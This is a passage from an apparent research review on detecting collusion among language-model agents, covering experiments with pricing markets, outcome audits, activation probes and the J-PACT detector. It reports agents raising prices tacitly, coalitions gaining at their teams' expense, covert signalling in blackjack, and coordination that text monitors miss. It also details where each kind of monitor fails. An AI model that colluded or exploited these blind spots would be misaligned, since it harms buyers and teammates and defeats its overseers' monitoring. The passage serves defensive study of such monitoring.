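| Typical split in the earlier experiment | 80 | 5 | 57.5 | 1,438 |

The typical split would count as severe collusion, even though its price is 9% below the competitive price and the firms gain nothing from it. The 50% figure therefore shows that language models often divide a market without communicating, but not how often this harms buyers. The fall to 5.6% should also be read cautiously, because the penalties targeted the same measures that the researchers used to score collusion. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms could learn to game fixed thresholds.

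*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) gives clearer evidence of restricted output. In a market of five firms that all used GPT-4, the four largest, which together held 95% of the market, produced less than in the Nash equilibrium, while the smallest produced more to take advantage of the high price. All five profited. Price-setting agents behave similarly. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes earlier work by Fish and colleagues in which agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level without communicating. Small changes to the wording of their instructions affected how much they colluded. In *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026), all three proprietary models tested kept prices above the Nash level with two firms and, to a lesser extent, with three.

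A communication graph of these markets would have no edges, as with the German petrol stations in the first section. Linking agents that write to and read from the same object, as an operator could have done on OpenAI's package server, wouldn't help either. Each firm's output enters a market history that the others read, so every pair of firms would be linked in every round, whether or not they were colluding. A transaction graph would show that most buyers of a product paid one seller, but that also happens when the seller is cheaper.

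The evidence is in the quantities and prices, and interpreting them requires knowing what competition would have produced. In the example above, the most profitable division leads to a price of 70, but honest competition would lead to the same price if both firms' costs were 10 higher. Researchers set the costs in a laboratory market, but the operator of a real market usually has to estimate them.

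### Loss to the common objective

Costs matter less when the agents are supposed to be working towards a shared goal, because the operator can measure how well they achieve it. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, use this idea to audit teams that assign software tasks, transfer hospital patients or schedule meetings. Each agent controls some of the decisions, and a formula $F$ scores the combined result. A coalition $S$ counts as collusive if its choices cost the team at least $\Delta$:

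$$F(\mathbf{x}^\star) - F(\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_S \oplus \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{-S}) \geq \Delta$$

Here $\mathbf{x}^\star$ is the best result, or in practice what the team achieves without collusion. The second term combines the coalition's actual choices with a fixed baseline for everyone else. If a team normally scores 100 and the coalition's choices reduce the score to 88, the loss is 12.

A coalition can also help itself without reducing the total. Nakamura and colleagues therefore calculate each agent's regret, meaning how much more it could have earned by changing only its own choice. The coalition's advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus that of its members. If the other agents' average regret is 0.25 and the members' is 0.05, the coalition's advantage is 0.20.

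The hospital tests show why both measures are necessary. Coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared resources and were told to benefit themselves usually gained an advantage, while the team's overall regret stayed at its normal level of 0.04 to 0.09. An operator who checked only overall regret would have missed them. When similar coalitions tried to harm the hospital at their own expense, overall regret rose to between 0.16 and 0.3.

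In the main experiment, the researchers tested 19 models by giving two ordinary agents a secret channel but no instruction to collude. A language model judge rated the messages for collusion from 0 to 5. The pair's advantage increased with 11 of the models, but the rating rose by a point or more with only two. So for at least nine models, the agents' actions suggested some collusion that the judge did not find in the messages. This is weak evidence of collusion because chance alone would produce an increase in about half of the models. The secret channel also gave the pair another way to communicate, which could have improved their work without any collusion.

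When the researchers told the pair to maximise their own joint reward, both measures rose with 15 of the 19 models, which is much harder to attribute to chance. But the models with the most suspicious messages didn't have the largest advantage. Nakamura and colleagues found "collusion on paper", where agents planned to collude but often chose actions that did not carry out the plan. Some were unable to carry it out, such as hospital departments that did not control the shared resources. In other tests, colluders who tried to persuade their teammates generally did better than those who didn't, but claiming authority or trading favours sometimes backfired because the colluders ended up competing for the same task.

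A judge that reads only messages would count these failed plans as collusion and miss harm that nobody discussed. Measuring outcomes avoids both mistakes, but it requires an agreed formula for success. These audits also assume that the auditor knows who is in the coalition. A platform with 11,874 agents has about 70 million possible pairs, and if an operator calculated the advantage of every pair, many honest ones would score highly by luck. A graph monitor could make the audits practical by proposing a few hundred groups to test.

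### Reading the models' internal activity

If colluders neither write down their plan nor cause obvious harm, a monitor can still examine their models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads and writes. A probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers. Rose and colleagues built NARCBench, a benchmark that tests whether probes can detect colluding groups. They trained probes on committee discussions in which some agents had private instructions to push for a particular decision, then combined the probes' scores for individual agents into a score for the group.

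The hardest test for a monitor that reads text is a blackjack game where one player counts cards and signals the count to a partner through casual remarks. On each of four open-weight models, the best way of combining probe scores separated colluding games from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. Claude Sonnet, given transcripts and a few examples from the probes' training data, caught 11 of 20 colluding games. But no single way of combining the scores was best across all tasks, so an operator who had to choose one in advance might do worse.

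Rose and colleagues report that their probes, trained on instructed collusion, transferred only partially to collusion that emerged without instructions. In one environment where collusion emerged this way, the agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes, so a text monitor would have had almost nothing to find.

In *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, Molinari and Bettineschi (2026) try to detect collusion without labelled examples. They use a recent technique that translates a model's activations into words the model is disposed to say, even if it never says them. Just before replying, 86 of 100 colluding agents were disposed to say words related to misrepresentation, concealment or remorse, compared with 33 of the same 100 agents under honest instructions.

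Their detector, J-PACT, looks for concepts that two agents share with each other but not with the rest of the team. Let $z_{i,c}$ be the share of concept $c$ in the activations of agent $i$, and $N$ the number of agents. The contrast for a pair is

$$r_{ij,c} = \Big[\,g_{ij,c} - \frac{1}{2(N-2)}\sum_{k \neq i,j}\big(g_{ik,c} + g_{jk,c}\big)\Big]_+, \qquad g_{ij,c} = \sqrt{z_{i,c}\,z_{j,c}}$$

where the subscript + means that negative values become zero. Suppose "conceal" has a share of 4% in two agents and 1% in the other two. Then $g$ is 4% for the pair and 2% between either of them and an outsider, so the contrast is 2%. If all four had a share of 4%, it would be zero. J-PACT averages the contrasts over many concepts and flags the team if its highest-scoring pair is suspicious enough. In effect it draws a graph whose edges are shared concepts, in which two agents can be linked without exchanging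 a message.

The table compares the average AUROC of J-PACT and NARCBench's probes across four models:

| Test | Probes trained on labelled collusion | J-PACT, without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Committee discussions | 0.993 | 0.921 |
| Blackjack signals | 0.999 | 0.991 |
| Other tasks with different roles | 0.729 | 0.519 |

J-PACT did barely better than guessing on the last set of tasks. It assumes that honest agents have similar roles, but in these tasks a developer might work with three reviewers, who naturally share concepts that the developer does not. It also had only one observation of each agent. J-PACT requires every agent in a group to use the same model, so it could not compare the agents of two companies that use different models. In a team of four, it can identify how the team divides into pairs but not which pair is colluding.

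### Told to collude, or deciding to

In NARCBench's instructed tests, every colluder is told to collude and no honest agent is, so a probe could score almost perfectly by detecting the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tested this in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* by adding agents that received the same instruction but refused it. A probe trained using Rose and colleagues' method could not tell these refusers from colluders (AUROC 0.46). Another published detector, which Mohsin and Rahman had to rebuild, flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

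Training a probe with refusers among its honest examples may not have solved the problem. The probe then separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1.00, but the refusers' prompts also contained a note saying that they had declined. When Mohsin and Rahman removed the instructions and private messages and had the probe score the same replies again, its AUROC fell to 0.61. In three repetitions with other models or another task, it fell to between 0.75 and 0.80. The probe had not been trained on prompts without instructions, which may explain part of the drop.

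Another comparison avoids that problem. When agents received the instruction but neither made a private deal nor voted for the colluders' option, the probe still flagged 59% of episodes, compared with 90% when they did either.

Testing a detector after the vote can also inflate its results, because the detector can identify successful collusion from the outcome. A simple rule that flagged any committee with a vote for the colluders' option had an AUROC of 0.990, but it can't be used before the vote. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the option in public before the vote, which limits what text monitors can detect. Even an ideal reader of everyone's public position caught only 5% of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

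Activations may still help detect collusion despite the critique. Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical instructions, let each one choose whether to collude, and trained a new probe on their choices. With the instructions removed, the probe separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73. When used to monitor whole committees, it caught 45% of collusion attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If 100 of 10,000 committees colluded, it would raise 45 correct alarms and 99 false ones. The researchers also trained the goal of colluding into some models, with no instruction in the prompt, and probes identified those agents with an AUROC of 0.995. They caution that the probes may have detected some other trace of that training.

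These tests did not include J-PACT, but the same doubt applies to it. Its colluding pairs receive an instruction that the other agents lack, so they may have words about concealment in common whether or not they follow the instruction. Molinari and Bettineschi's blackjack results are less open to this objection. Swapping the internal signals for a "hot" and a "negative" count raised the share of negative hands that the receiving agent read as hot from 2% to 57%, so the model was evidently using the hidden count, not just storing an instruction.

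How much the distinction matters depends on the operator's response. An agent with a secret instruction to collude is worth investigating even if it refuses, because somebody gave it that instruction. But excluding the agent would punish it for refusing. A pricing agent that keeps its prices high only because it expects a price war if it cuts them may have no instruction to collude and no intention to deceive, so a probe trained on secret plots could have nothing to detect.

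### Who holds which evidence

Different parties usually hold these kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Who can usually collect it | What it can add | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | The platform or payment network | Which agents had contact, and when | Misses tacit collusion and unlogged channels |
| Outcomes | The marketplace or the team's operator | Whether anyone lost by it, and how much | Needs a reliable picture of honest behaviour |
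| Text | The agents' owners, or a platform that carries their messages | Plans, roles and attempts to hide | Misses unspoken plans and includes failed ones |
| Activations | Whoever runs the model | Signals that agents never write down | May detect an instruction instead of a decision |

One company running its own team of agents on an open-weight model could collect all four. A marketplace where many companies' agents trade would normally have only the first two. It cannot read a seller's private reasoning, and even the seller may have no access to the model's activations if it rents the model from an AI company. Access to the seller's reasoning may not be enough anyway, since *Faithful yet Collusive* argues that monitoring reasoning cannot detect collusion among pricing agents.

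If three sales agents take turns winning a buyer's contract, as in the example from the section on intruders, the sequence of winners would give the marketplace a reason to investigate. The graph could then show whether the agents had been in contact, but finding no contact would not clear them, because each could have learned the pattern from past results. If the marketplace's rules let it inspect the sellers' records, messages assigning turns would be strong evidence of an agreement. Without such messages, the marketplace could still change the auction, for instance by hiding past winners.

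Requiring two kinds of evidence before raising an alarm could also reduce false alarms. Suppose 100 of 100,000 agents collude, and a graph monitor and an outcome monitor each catch 60% of colluders and wrongly flag 1% of honest agents. About 6% of each monitor's alarms would be correct. If their errors were independent, both monitors would flag 36 colluders and about ten honest agents, so 78% of the joint alarms would be correct. However, 64 colluders would escape, including any tacit colluders that the graph monitor cannot detect.

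The two monitors' errors are unlikely to be fully independent. An honest team of specialists may have dense links and also dominate its market, so both monitors could flag it. If half of the graph monitor's 999 false alarms came from such teams and the outcome monitor flagged them too, about 500 honest agents would appear on both lists, and only about 7% of the joint alarms would be correct. No published study appears to have measured how often graph and outcome monitors wrongly flag the same agents.
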